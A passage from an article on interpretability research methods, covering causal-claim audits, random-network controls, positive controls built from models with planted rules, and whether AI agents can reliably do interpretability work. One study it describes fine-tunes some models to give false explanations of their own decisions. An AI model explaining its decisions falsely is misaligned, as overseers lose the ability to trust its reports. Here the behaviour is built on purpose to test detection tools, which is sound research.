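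None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a measure of success, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without separating the two. In a second audit, of 30 papers, they again report no such sections, and count 19 to 26 papers that treat success measures this way, depending on the coding rule. But the coders in that audit worked from abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. Lin and Liu also chose the ten papers in the first audit by hand. The counts are therefore weak evidence about the field, but the advice is sound without them.

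They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For Qwen3, a researcher could list the assumption that the two sites don't interact and test it by holding the line break fixed. If the rhyme then stopped changing, the researcher would withdraw the claim that the line break has no role.

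### Controls against false positives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in them. They had run a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar errors, and proposes repeating each analysis on networks with random weights. If a probe scores *t* on the trained network and the researcher also tests *B* random ones, then

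*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least *t*) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three standard probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the test. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained network's final layers did significantly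 better than the random ones, but much of the information the probe could extract was already in the embeddings.

Rhyme probes have the same problem. The cue word contains the rhyme sound, and even random attention may carry some information about it to the line break. Running Ma and Rui's probe on a Qwen3-32B with random weights would show how much. Researchers may not need to build many complete random networks, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives that need less compute, such as randomising one block, shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random. The control has to suit the tool. Rotating the activations should barely change a linear probe's score, so rotation is a better control for tools that read particular neurons or features.

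Each control answers a different question.

| Control | Question | Version for couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Did training produce the information? | run the same probe on a randomised Qwen3-32B |
| Control labels | Can the probe simply memorise its inputs? | assign each cue word to a made-up rhyme group |
| Unrelated donor prompt | Would any disturbance have this effect? | patch in an activation from a sentence about the weather |
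| Positive control | Can the tool find something known to be there? | patch the cue word, or use a model with a planted plan |

Ma and Rui's donor test produced a clear comparison of this kind. With one pair of prompts, patching the cue word redirected up to 90 per cent of Qwen3-32B's completions, while the upper limits of the 95 per cent intervals for the two controls, the weather sentence and zeros, never exceeded 17 per cent. This makes the positive result at the cue word more convincing, but it can't explain the null result at the line break, because only a positive control can show whether a tool can detect its target.

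### Models with a known answer

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues built positive controls by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, each by its own known rule. One group, for example, decides whether to buy a car from ten facts such as its price, colour and year, but each model's rule uses only one to four of them. The researchers also trained some models to explain their rule truthfully and others to give a false explanation, and gave the rest no training in explanation.

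A language model then received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted further decisions. The table shows its accuracy.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
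| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The only tools that helped consistently were gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to small changes in each fact, and relevance patching, a related method. When a model's explanations of its decisions were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as using any tool.

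Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but only 2 per cent for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact it was, whatever the rule. A plan-reading tool could fail in the same way by listing rhyming words whenever the text is a poem, without showing which one the model will use.

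The gains are modest. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree and used only the ten decisions scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three conditions. In the third condition, it almost matched the best tool without any access to the network. The test may also put sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing at a disadvantage. Their dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, which was made before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also changed only attention weights, while the transcoders used in circuit tracing model the perceptrons.

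These rules are not plans, and there appears to be no comparable collection of models with planted plans. For couplets, a researcher could make such a model by letting the second line attend to the first only through the line break, then fine-tuning the model until it rhymes again. All the rhyme information would then have to pass through the line break, so a patching test that found nothing there would be faulty, and a probe that found nothing would have missed information that was there.

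### Can AI agents do the work?

Much of this work is routine programming, so language-model agents might reduce the effort it takes. Barez and colleagues describe agents that choose and run probes, autoencoders and causal tests. It is unclear whether researchers can trust the agents' results.

Comparing an interpretability agent's answers with published findings is a poor way to test it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six earlier studies and asked what each component did. Its answers often matched the published ones, but Claude could recite one of the circuits from memory, including the heads' numbers and roles, and could guess the outline of another. The published answers also weren't always right. One supposed "previous-token head" attended most to the previous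 token in only 42 per cent of 150 new examples.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the results for the memorised circuit with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70 per cent of the results were shuffled, then fell substantially. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, though memory may have helped it at lower noise levels. Although the agent designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls per component, it did not consistently do better than a single prompt containing a fixed set of results.

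An agent studying a newly released model can't recite a published answer, but there is also no published answer to check its work against. Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't need one. If an agent is right that two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings and 0.02 to 0.21 for experts' groupings.

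In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers whose circuits were known from the programs behind them, to avoid memorisation. Agents chose the right one of five roles for up to 79 per cent of components (always choosing the most common role would give 44 per cent) and described the overall task correctly in up to 83 per cent of cases. They were weaker at describing individual components, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses from what they observed, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests, code errors or unresolved hypotheses.

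Agents seem to be better at finding features that correlate with a concept than features that cause the model to express it. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, agents had to find the feature for a given concept among 131,072 features of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The best scored 92.9 out of 100 on picking a feature that responds to the right texts, close to the experts' 98.9. On steering the model towards the concept, the best score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' features. Some of the experts' features were public steering presets, which probably widened the gap.

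The system that Du and Chung tested on the Sokoban agent had the same weakness, and it also missed the finding that the agent plans from both ends. The original paper may have been in the training data of the system's models, but other systems built on the same models recovered far less, so memorization alone doesn't explain the result. One of the paper's authors rated 24 research proposals that went beyond the original findings, all produced by the system's agents, and gave 75 per cent of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5.

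These figures suggest that agents can already do much of the routine work of adapting a tool, such as aligning tokens, running the sweep and refitting probes. This may not cost much. Zhong and colleagues had an agent try 78 variants of a prediction method in about 25 hours for roughly $600. But the best variant improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points and used no new kind of signal.

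*MechRL* (2026) reduces the work in another way, by training a single procedure to find circuits. The procedure then works on new behaviours without a fresh search, though a new model could still need new training.

Choosing the concept and designing the causal test are harder to delegate to an agent. Newer models may do both better than Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, but they will also have been trained on more of the literature that evaluators use to check them. For now, it seems safest for researchers to set the definition and the controls themselves, let an agent run the experiments, and trust its null results only if it also finds a deliberately planted plan.
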